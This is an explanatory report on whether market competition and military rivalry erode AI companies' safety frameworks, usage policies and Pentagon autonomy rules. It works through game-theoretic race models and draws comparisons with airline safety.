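# Do profits and military rivalry erode AI companies' safety and ethics commitments?

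## Companies, military buyers and the commitments at stake

Companies that develop artificial intelligence compete for customers, investors and engineers, and in recent years many have also competed for military contracts. Governments compete to have better weapons than their rivals, and some want to sell those weapons abroad. A common claim in the debate on AI is that both kinds of competition weaken commitments to safety and ethics. On this view, a company that spends months testing a model, or turns a customer away on principle, falls behind one that does neither, and a state that waits until a weapon is reliable may face an enemy that did not wait. Companies and governments would then abandon promises that were easy to keep when they made them, even if most would have preferred to keep them.

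People respond to the claim in three ways. Those who accept it tend to see a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from restraint but anyone who holds back alone loses. Others reply that markets reward safety, because buyers avoid products that fail and will pay for a supplier's good reputation. A third group, which includes officials at the US Department of Defense, doubts that a supplier's limits are the ones worth protecting, because it believes an elected government should decide what its armed forces may do. One official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that responsibility for the lawful use of AI "rests with the human operator and the chain of command".

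### Suppliers and buyers

A developer is a company that trains AI models, and a frontier developer trains the most capable ones. The main American frontier developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, xAI and Meta. They build general-purpose models, mainly for businesses and the public, but the model that drafts a contract for a law firm can also summarise intercepted messages for an intelligence agency. All of them except Meta won Pentagon contracts in 2025. (The Trump administration calls the Pentagon the Department of War, so documents from 2026 use both names.)

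Defence technology firms were founded to sell to armed forces and intelligence agencies. Palantir writes software that pulls data together for analysts and commanders. Anduril builds drones and the software that runs them, and Helsing, a German company, builds strike drones and AI for combat aircraft. Palantir's Maven Smart System shows how far such software has moved into command. It grew out of a project that the Pentagon started in 2017 to pick out objects in imagery and video, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary made Maven a formal programme. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, treats Maven as effectively the backbone of the Pentagon's plan to link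 the sensors and weapons of all the services.

Traditional arms makers such as Lockheed Martin depend on long contracts for aircraft and missiles. They now compete directly with the newcomers. The Army gave both Lockheed Martin and Anduril prototype contracts for its new command-and-control network, with each company leading its own team.

The Pentagon is the largest single buyer, and it wants large numbers of autonomous systems quickly. It set up a Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million and then asked Congress for roughly $54 billion for fiscal year 2027, by CSIS's figures. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that two officials, in a memo of 30 November, set 1 October 2027 as the start date for a new four-star command for unmanned forces.

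Governments also regulate the companies they buy from, including which weapons manufacturers may sell abroad. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes a shift in Washington. The Trump administration had given AI developers a fair amount of freedom, but in June 2026 it issued an executive order on AI security and a national security memorandum within days of each other. As both buyer and regulator, a government can want speed and care from the same supplier. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directs agencies to make the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay" and to assure that every system is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

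### What developers promise

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on the tests and safeguards it requires before training or releasing a dangerous model. Anthropic (2023) issued the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had reached version 3.3 by May 2026. The policy has worked by setting thresholds. The company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help with making a biological weapon, tests its models for that ability, and tightens its security and filters once a model has it. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that "reaching certain Capability Thresholds requires us to upgrade our safeguards". It rewrote the policy in February 2026. The company drafts the text, runs the tests and can amend either. Since April 2026 the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has served as an internal check and may ask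 for outside review of the company's risk reports.

OpenAI's counterpart is its Preparedness Framework. Law has begun to cover the same ground as this voluntary promise. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its practices, including those "that go beyond current legal requirements".

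A usage policy sets rules for what customers may do with a developer's models. It commits the developer only to enforcing those rules, whereas a safety framework limits the developer's own conduct. Developers can change the usage rules in individual contracts, so the public policy may not show what a military customer has agreed to.

Anthropic's usage limits have caused the most dispute. Early in 2026 the company rejected contract changes that, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, would have removed "safeguards against use of its AI models in fully autonomous weapons systems" and in domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted an "any lawful use" term, which lets it use a model for any legal purpose, regardless of the supplier's usage policy. GAO noted that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy had already included freedom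 from such policies in its definition of responsible AI.

### What the Pentagon promises

Governments have rules of their own for military AI. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles:

- Responsible: staff exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and stay answerable for how they develop and use AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
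- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- Reliable: each capability has "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: engineers build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch off a system that misbehaves.

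In 2021 the Pentagon restated its approach as six working tenets, on topics such as oversight and testing. The tenets have limited force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, described the 2021 document as "a memo" and "not a department instruction" (NPR, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

The principles have a firmer basis for weapons, because Directive 3000.09 incorporates them. The Pentagon first issued this directive in 2012, and the current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." Its central clause requires engineers to design weapons with autonomous functions so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever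 they use force.

That clause does not ban machines that choose their own targets, though many people think it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", and the experts who spoke to Breaking Defense, a trade publication, found no major new limits in the 2023 revision. The official quoted by NOTUS in 2026 nonetheless cited the directive to support the view that a human operator "has always been in the loop", but a commander could satisfy the clause by deciding where, when and against what to launch a weapon, and leave the choice of each target to the machine.

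The directive does require two under secretaries (for policy and for research) and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. The weapon needs a second approval before it is fielded, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. A substantial change to the algorithms, the mission or the intended targets restarts the process. Designers must also show through realistic trials that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts, and that it will break off an attack or request instructions if it cannot finish within the time and area its commander intended.

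The directive has wide exemptions. It does not require senior review for weapons whose targets an operator selects, or for supervised systems that protect bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones by firing on incoming equipment. It does not cover cyber tools, mines or unarmed platforms. Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, objected that the revision still let officials waive some reviews and left key terms ambiguous. Under the directive, foreign sales go through the existing checks on technology security and disclosure, and the under secretary for policy approves the department's position on them.

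The most important gap for frontier developers is that the directive covers only weapons, and a model that sifts intelligence and proposes targets for a person to approve is hard to classify. CSIS wants the Pentagon to count software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without an operator, regardless of the hardware it runs on. A contributor to Just Security, a law and policy journal, wants to tighten the definitions without an overhaul, and complains that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. The Congressional Research Service (2026) finds no agreed definition in international forums either. A supplier and a general can therefore both reject autonomous weapons but mean different systems by the term.

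The directive may soon change. In June 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version had been publicly reported by early December, so the 2023 text remains the standard for comparison.

### Safety, reliability and ethical limits

People on all sides of the dispute use "safe", "reliable" and "ethical" almost interchangeably, which causes much confusion. A system is safe if it does not cause harm. It is reliable if it does what its makers and users intend. The White House defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Ethical limits concern what people may use a system for, however well it works.

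Safety, reliability and adherence to ethical limits can each decline while the others hold. A chatbot that gives accurate instructions for growing a pathogen is reliable but very unsafe. A drone that lands whenever it loses its radio link may hurt nobody, but it is too unreliable to be useful to a unit under electronic attack. A surveillance system that never misidentifies a face can still serve a purpose its makers once ruled out. A targeting tool whose users observe every ethical restriction could still kill the wrong people if nobody has tested it in fog.

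The commitments protect different things. Safety frameworks deal mostly with safety, and usage policies mostly with ethical limits. Directive 3000.09 largely covers reliability and human responsibility for force, and takes most of its limits on targets from the law of war. Evidence about one kind of commitment is therefore weak evidence about another. For example, a military buyer may insist on reliable weapons while asking its supplier to drop an ethical limit.

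### What counts as erosion

A commitment erodes when a company weakens, drops or breaks it because keeping it would mean losing sales, speed or market position. A state might do the same to avoid losing an export order, or losing time to a rival. Showing erosion requires evidence of both the weakening and its cause. Weaker wording alone does not establish the motive, and commercial pressure is nearly always present, so it does not prove that protection fell.

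A company that corrects a mistaken rule has not eroded its commitments, though outsiders may find it hard to tell correction from erosion. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it lengthened the interval to six months. It said that rushed testers are worse at drawing out what a model can do. That is a plausible reason, since a poor test can miss a dangerous ability. But the change also halved how often the company had to test, and a company under less pressure might have hired more testers. The disclosure contains no evidence that competition caused the change, so the episode does not qualify as erosion, although outsiders can settle little from the company's own explanation.

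Replacing a voluntary promise with a law that requires at least as much is not erosion either. If OpenAI dropped a voluntary test because California now required the same one, the public would lose nothing, but if California required less, the difference would need explaining.

Commitments can also fail in practice while their wording stays the same. NPR reported that GAO surveyed ten officials about Pentagon AI projects, some of which were at an early stage. Four said their requirements were not aligned with the responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. To call this shortfall erosion, one would have to show that the department left the posts empty for the sake of speed rather than to save money or through neglect.

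Commitments with built-in exceptions are the hardest case. A competitor clause in a safety framework makes a developer's safeguards depend on what its rivals do, so a developer that invokes the clause breaks no promise. But if the developer added the clause to an existing framework to avoid falling behind, its commitment eroded when it made that change.

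## The case that competition erodes safety and ethics

People who hold this view seldom accuse anyone of bad faith. Some of their earlier warnings concerned military AI. In *State of AI* (2019), written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, Gronlund likened government investment in autonomous weapons to the nuclear arms race and objected that it "incentivizes speed over safety and ethics". Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote in CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) that the real danger for each country was the perception of a race, which would "prompt everyone to rush to deploy unsafe AI systems".

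Developers have had the same worry about themselves. In its Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI was concerned that the final stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race that left too little time for safety. AGI here means systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The company promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, doubts that good intentions are enough with billions at stake.

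In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They stated that AI may soon automate AI research, that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to control them, and that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026).

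The signatories are good witnesses to the pressure because they know it first-hand. They also have an interest in blaming it, since a company that attributes its speed to its rivals has less to explain about its own choices. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) acknowledges that some critics suspect government intervention would mainly protect the incumbents. The statement also concerns the pace of research, and a developer can race while keeping every promise in its safety framework, so the signatures are evidence of pressure but not of a broken commitment.

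### How the pressure reaches a commitment

Competition most directly affects safety testing, because a rival can get ahead while a company runs its tests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one company cuts its safety tests to release sooner, and the others cut theirs to keep up. They all end up with less safety than they wanted and in much the same competitive positions as before.

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft with tilting rotors, to show how haste can override a military's usual caution. The programme was behind schedule and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow pattern, which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. But organisations cut tests for many reasons besides competition. In this case, the programme manager blamed a funding deadline, and no foreign rival was about to field a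 better aircraft of this kind.

Buyers can also refuse to purchase unless a developer drops a limit on use. In the Department of War's January AI strategy (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. A developer with a stricter usage policy then has to waive it for that customer or lose the business. Google, Meta and OpenAI have all lifted earlier bans on military use of their models, according to Harvard's Belfer Center, though the timing alone does not show why.

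A developer may want to refuse a contract that a competitor would accept. Refusing would then change little except who gets the money, so the developer may decide that it would do more good by taking the contract and arguing for restraint from inside. If it still refuses, the less scrupulous competitor gains the revenue, the engineers and the customer's trust. Safeguards can therefore weaken across the market even if no company weakens its own. This argument assumes that the competitor is willing to sell and that its product is about as good. A buyer that cannot easily replace the developer has a reason to compromise.

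Governments may demand less proof because they fear falling behind. Hegseth's strategy rests on the judgment that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means a system pursues the goals its makers intended. He created a board that can waive any requirement not in statute. He also ordered staff to remove "blockers" in areas including test and evaluation. In a speech covered by Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he called such barriers "operational risks". It is unclear from his wording whether he wanted faster tests or fewer.

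*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes this reasoning to its extreme, suggesting that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag behind a rival. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) raises the more immediate concern that shifted risk thresholds weaken long-established principles of safety engineering, under which many AI systems would be unfit for military use.

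### Two firms and a skipped test

A small example shows why good intentions may not be enough. Two firms compete for a market worth 10. If both test their products carefully, each earns 5. If only one skips testing, it gets to market first and takes all 10. Each firm that skips testing has a 20% chance of an accident. If there are one or more accidents, each firm loses 4, because customers and regulators turn on the whole industry.

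A firm that skips alone has an expected payoff of 10 minus 20% of 4, or 9.2. Its careful rival sells nothing and still bears the expected damage, so it gets −0.8. If both skip, they split the market again, but the chance of at least one accident rises to 36% and each firm's expected payoff is 3.56. The table lists firm A's payoff first.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 5, 5 | −0.8, 9.2 |
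| A skips | 9.2, −0.8 | 3.56, 3.56 |

Firm A does better by skipping whether B tests (9.2 against 5) or skips (3.56 against −0.8). Skipping is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other firm does, and the same holds for B. So both firms skip, and each gets 3.56 instead of the 5 it would get if both tested, which makes this a collective action problem.

Suppose a firm also faces a penalty L if its own system fails. A firm that skips testing has an accident one time in five, so the penalty costs it L/5 on average. Testing becomes the better choice once L exceeds 21 if the rival tests, or 21.8 if the rival skips testing, so it is the dominant choice only above 21.8. Between 21 and 21.8, each firm does best by matching its rival.

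The penalty has to be more than twice the value of the entire market because skipping a test has no bad consequence four times out of five. A penalty of 21.8 might not deter a firm at all if the firm would go bankrupt long before paying it.

Formal models of AI races often have this structure but are more complicated. In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round, and the unsafe choice always earns more in that round. At the end, accumulated risk can wipe out everything the leading company has earned. This possible loss works like the penalty L, because a company that develops unsafely may lose its own earnings.

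### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

The best-known race model replaces the choice between testing and skipping with a sliding scale. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The model has four main quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a ceiling μ. A high μ means that skill matters a lot and cutting corners gains little.
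- *s* is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is its capability minus its precautions, *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to everyone else, and a disaster is worth 0 to all.

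Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team trims its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. Trimming also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. At the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own choice, the gain and loss are equal, so *s* = μ/(*en*). If this exceeds 1, the teams take full precautions.

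More rivals erode safety further because each team's recklessness is less likely to matter, while the benefit of cutting precautions stays the same. Enmity between teams also erodes safety by raising the value of beating the others.

If teams in the model know only their own capability, a team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weaker teams take more risks to compensate. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The leader can be careful if its lead is large, but has to cut precautions if another team is close behind.

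With μ set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Only own known | All known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, because a team that does not know it is behind, or that a rival is close, has no special reason to gamble. The ranking of the other two conditions can reverse when both μ and enmity are low. Adding teams can also reduce risk. If teams know only their own capability, just the weak ones take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field. At μ = 4 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

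These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured μ or *e* for any real developer, and the model assumes that each team chooses only once, in a race with a single prize. The model is useful for showing the direction of the effects. It suggests, for instance, that publishing a ranking that shows which developers are nearly level could do harm.

### When restraint holds

In the two-firm example, even complete trust doesn't help unless something else first changes the payoffs, because a firm does better by skipping tests even when its rival is certain to test. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019, all then at OpenAI) lists trust as one of five conditions that favour cooperation. The other four correspond to the cells of the payoff table. Companies are more likely to be careful together if they gain a lot from mutual care,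 if they lose a lot from mutual carelessness, if a company that is careful alone does not lose too much, and if one that cheats alone does not gain too much. The example fails mainly on the last two.

Economists' models disagree about whether a greater shared danger makes rivals more cautious. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it has no effect, because the catastrophe enters every rival's payoff in the same way and so cancels out when each decides whether to wait. Fudenberg and Koh find that greater danger can lead to restraint. Their two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the leading AI model gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study. At intermediate levels,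 the firms may either race or hold back, and when the risk is high enough, only restraint remains.

The two results differ in whether a company believes its own choice changes the odds of a disaster. If it expects a rival to cause the disaster anyway, holding back won't prevent it. In the two-firm example, each firm that skips safety work adds to the danger, so taking care becomes each firm's best choice, whatever the other does, once the loss to each from an accident rises from 4 to more than 31.25. Companies that think the risk is small have less reason to hold back, and neither calculation includes harm to outsiders.

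Information also affects the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model differently from the teams in Armstrong's. The firms can observe and respond to each other, so secrecy makes restraint fragile, because a firm that hides its progress can build a lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong's teams cannot react to each other, so information only shows which of them need to take risks. Real developers release systems every few months and follow one another closely, which resembles Fudenberg and Koh's model more, although they also keep their strongest systems private for a time.

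Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the difference between racing and restraint. In the model, three companies decide how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Each gains from arriving early and bears only part of the danger it adds. In the main scenario, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A common rule for all three would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. One company slowing down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly.

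The numbers depend heavily on the inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the strength of the contest so that the companies would choose the racing speed he had assumed. The model can therefore show only what might follow if real developers race, not that they do. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed speed.

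In this model, forcing every company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, lowers the risk only to about 54%. Most of the risk comes from moving fast rather than from skimping on safety, so a safety framework that requires more tests without requiring more time would leave much of it in place.

### Does care cost speed, and does the winner take most?

All these models depend on care losing developers money or time. Askell and colleagues give reasons to think it does. Careful developers pay for better data, more testing and research on social effects. They may delay a release, abandon a project or turn down profitable work, such as some kinds of facial recognition. Care also slows developers down if the same staff and money could have produced a less constrained product sooner.

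The time a precaution takes probably varies from one to the next. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens can run while engineers work on the next model, but a month of testing before release delays the release by a month. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft on competition between states, treats the sharpness of this trade-off between safety and speed as one of the factors that determine how much risk rivals take. Usage limits barely involve this trade-off. A ban on mass surveillance, for example, does not slow a developer down, though it may lose the company a customer.

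The assumption that the winner takes most is weaker. In the example, if a firm that skips testing while its rival tests wins 55% of the market instead of all of it, it can expect 4.7, less than the 5 it would earn by testing. Testing is also the better reply to a rival that skips (3.7 against 3.56), so both firms test and no penalty is needed. The result that both firms skip testing therefore depends on a first mover gaining much more than a few points of market share.

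AI developers may not gain so much from being first. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers often do better than pioneers, because they can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes. They say their own analysis covers more pessimistic scenarios. Arbel and Tokson go further in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), arguing that AI knowledge leaks too quickly for a lead to last. OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and said little about its methods, yet the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Customers also switch easily between models and care about cost as well as intelligence. Gan's model supports this reasoning. In it, if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace.

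But companies can still rush in a market where nobody keeps a lead. If customers can switch in an afternoon, a developer that delays a release by a month may lose a large part of that month's sales. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that companies in a race with no finish line still have an incentive to speed up to stay ahead, especially when the gap between them is small. Leaks of knowledge between companies make a winner-take-all prize less plausible but do little to relieve the pressure for quarterly results. The main exception would be AI that improves itself so fast that a small lead grows, but Arbel and Tokson doubt this would happen because hardware and electricity would become bottlenecks.

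### Is military AI an arms race?

Scharre, who had warned in 2019 about the perception of a race, argued in 2021 that the competition was not an arms race. He used Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which an arms race is abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more countries because of their rivalry. Military spending normally grows 4 to 5% a year, and in an arms race it grows more than 10%. An outside estimate put the Pentagon's AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. AI is also a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile.

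CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* adds that companies chasing profit and market share produce most of the innovation, and that the leading ones are not building weapons. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign-policy magazine, agrees that the breakthroughs come from industry, but concludes that market forces, which governments do not fully control, therefore drive the military rivalry.

Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure, and they respond in kind. Both sides can end up worse off even without spending wildly. He fears that armies might automate more and more decisions to keep up with one another until battles move faster than commanders can follow, much as automated trading has caused sudden crashes in financial markets. He also fears that they might field systems before testing them properly.

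He also acknowledges that commanders want weapons they can trust, and that military equipment often has to meet tougher standards than its civilian equivalent. But armed forces tolerate accidents that few other employers would. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents outside combat between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the services. Slow procurement doesn't ensure safety either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

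Some of the 2021 evidence is out of date. The Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for autonomous warfare in fiscal year 2027, more than ten times the figure Scharre used for all AI research. The two figures are not directly comparable, since a request is not an appropriation and drones have hardware costs that software does not. Wallace's test would also require a similar surge in a rival's spending, driven by the competition. Scharre has kept to his view. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI at around 1% of the US defence budget and described an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the military that learns to use the technology best.

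If Scharre is right that militaries will cut corners when they merely believe they are in a race, then talk of a race can itself make AI less safe. Arbel and Tokson agree with him, and suspect that race talk also gives developers a "convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. Scharre advised governments not to claim there is an "AI arms race" because this could encourage others to take shortcuts. Hegseth used that phrase in his 2026 strategy, and told the department that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future".

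## The case that markets reward safety, tested against other industries

Many business buyers would favor the more careful supplier, unlike the buyers in the two-firm example, who all went to the firm that skipped its tests. A bank that uses an AI model to answer customers has to deal with the fallout when the model invents a refund policy, so it has reason to pay more for a supplier it trusts and to leave one that lets it down. Accidents also damage a supplier's reputation, and courts can make it pay for the harm. On this view, safety testing is part of what the customer buys, so a company that cuts it is selling a worse product.

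The same argument applies to weapons, since an army has no use for one that fails in battle or attacks its own side.

When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it hoped that other frontier developers would adopt the same approach and start a "race to the top", in which companies competed to solve safety problems. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei gave the example of interpretability, the study of how models work internally. He said Anthropic had invested in it before it had any commercial use, and rivals set up their own teams after recruits told them this work was why they had chosen Anthropic. The example is imperfect, because Chris Olah, who leads this work at Anthropic, had earlier done similar research at Google and OpenAI.

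The argument works only if the careful company stays near the frontier, since rivals have little reason to copy a company that is losing customers. The argument therefore also gives Anthropic a justification for building the systems it warns about. Rivals have followed Anthropic in publishing safety policies, OpenAI three months later with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with a framework of its own. But the British government had also asked leading developers for written safety policies before its summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example was not the only possible cause. Rivals who copy a written policy also may not copy a decision to delay a release, which costs far more.

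In an older example, Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let rival carmakers use its patent for free, but most American cars got shoulder belts only when a federal rule required them from 1968. Volvo's earlier use of the belt presumably made the rule easier to write.

### How a reputation can enforce a promise

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when reputation is enough to keep a firm honest. In their model, buyers cannot judge a product's quality until they have used it, and no court will enforce a promise about quality. Buyers who receive a poor product tell all the others, and nobody pays that firm for high quality again.

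Even this severe punishment fails to deter cheating if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product. An honest firm then makes no profit, so it loses nothing when customers leave, while a firm that cheats makes a profit once. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality. A firm will keep its promise of quality only if the price stays far enough above cost that it would lose more in future profits than it would gain by cheating. Klein and Leffler call the excess over cost a price premium.

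A simplified version shows how large the premium must be. Suppose a careful product costs 100 to make, a careless one costs 60, and interest is 5% a year. A firm that passes off the careless product as the careful one saves 40 once. A firm that stays honest earns the premium *P* each time the buyer returns. If the buyer returns every year, those premiums are worth *P*/0.05 today. Honesty pays if that exceeds 40, so the premium must be above 2. In general, the premium must exceed *r* × *S*, where *S* is the saving from cheating and *r* is the interest rate over the time between purchases.

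Klein and Leffler assume that buyers always find out when a firm cheats. If buyers find out only with probability *d*, a firm that cheats has only that chance of losing its future profits, so the premium must exceed *r* × *S*/*d*. The table gives the smallest premium that keeps the firm honest.

| | Buyers always find out | Buyers find out one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer returns every year | 2 | 20 |
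| Buyer returns every ten years | 25 | 252 |

In the worst case, buyers would have to pay 352 for something that costs 100 to make. Few would pay that much, so reputation alone could not sustain quality in such a market.

This arithmetic keeps sales constant. In the full model, a cheating firm also sells more while the deception lasts. A large enough premium can still keep firms honest if the extra sales are less than 1/*r* times normal sales, or twenty times at 5% interest. That limit matters for products that cost almost nothing to copy. Klein and Leffler give the example of money, which costs so little to print and is so tempting to overprint that governments usually supply it. A developer can also copy an AI model for almost nothing, but running each copy takes computing power, which limits how fast the developer can expand.

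So reputation protects quality if buyers can judge quality soon after they buy, buy often, and bear the harm from poor quality themselves. The third condition is easy to overlook because customers are the only victims in the model. Bystanders can't punish a firm by no longer buying from it. Liability can supply the missing incentive by making the firm compensate them, but a court must first establish what went wrong. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many AI developers disclose too little about their safety measures and testing for outsiders to check their claims or assign liability.

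The theory also implies that fierce competition removes the profits that keep a firm honest, which is awkward for people who trust markets to keep products safe.

### Airlines and aircraft makers

Airlines come close to meeting all three conditions. Crashes make the news immediately, many passengers fly repeatedly, and most of the victims are on board.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 to test whether lower profits went with more accidents. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin in the previous year, because a crash can reduce profits in the year it happens. She also controlled for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan flying, and conditions that affected all airlines in a given year. Airlines with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) had 7.4% fewer accidents. At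 the rates of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

The main estimate falls just short of statistical significance at the usual level, but it becomes larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline only with itself over time. Good managers who both made money and avoided accidents are therefore unlikely to explain the link between profits and accidents. The link was strongest at small airlines, and she found no clear link at the largest. At small airlines between 1981 and 1986, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4 to 8% fewer reported incidents, which are hazards that stop short of an accident.

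Deregulation is a more direct test of competition's effect on safety than profit is. Congress freed domestic airlines to compete on fares and routes in 1978, and new carriers entered the market. Rose found no increase in accident risk afterwards. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept regulating safety, so airlines competing on fares still had to meet its requirements.

A later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 complicates the link between profit and safety. Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, found that airlines were safest when they were doing either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal, the chance of an accident fell by 7%. The riskiest airlines may therefore be those close enough to a profit target to reach it with small cuts. Madsen doubted that managers made such cuts consciously.

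US airlines have become so safe that Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, puts the risk of dying on one over a recent five-year period at almost zero. He credits shared data and cooperation, which one might expect companies to avoid if they compete on safety.

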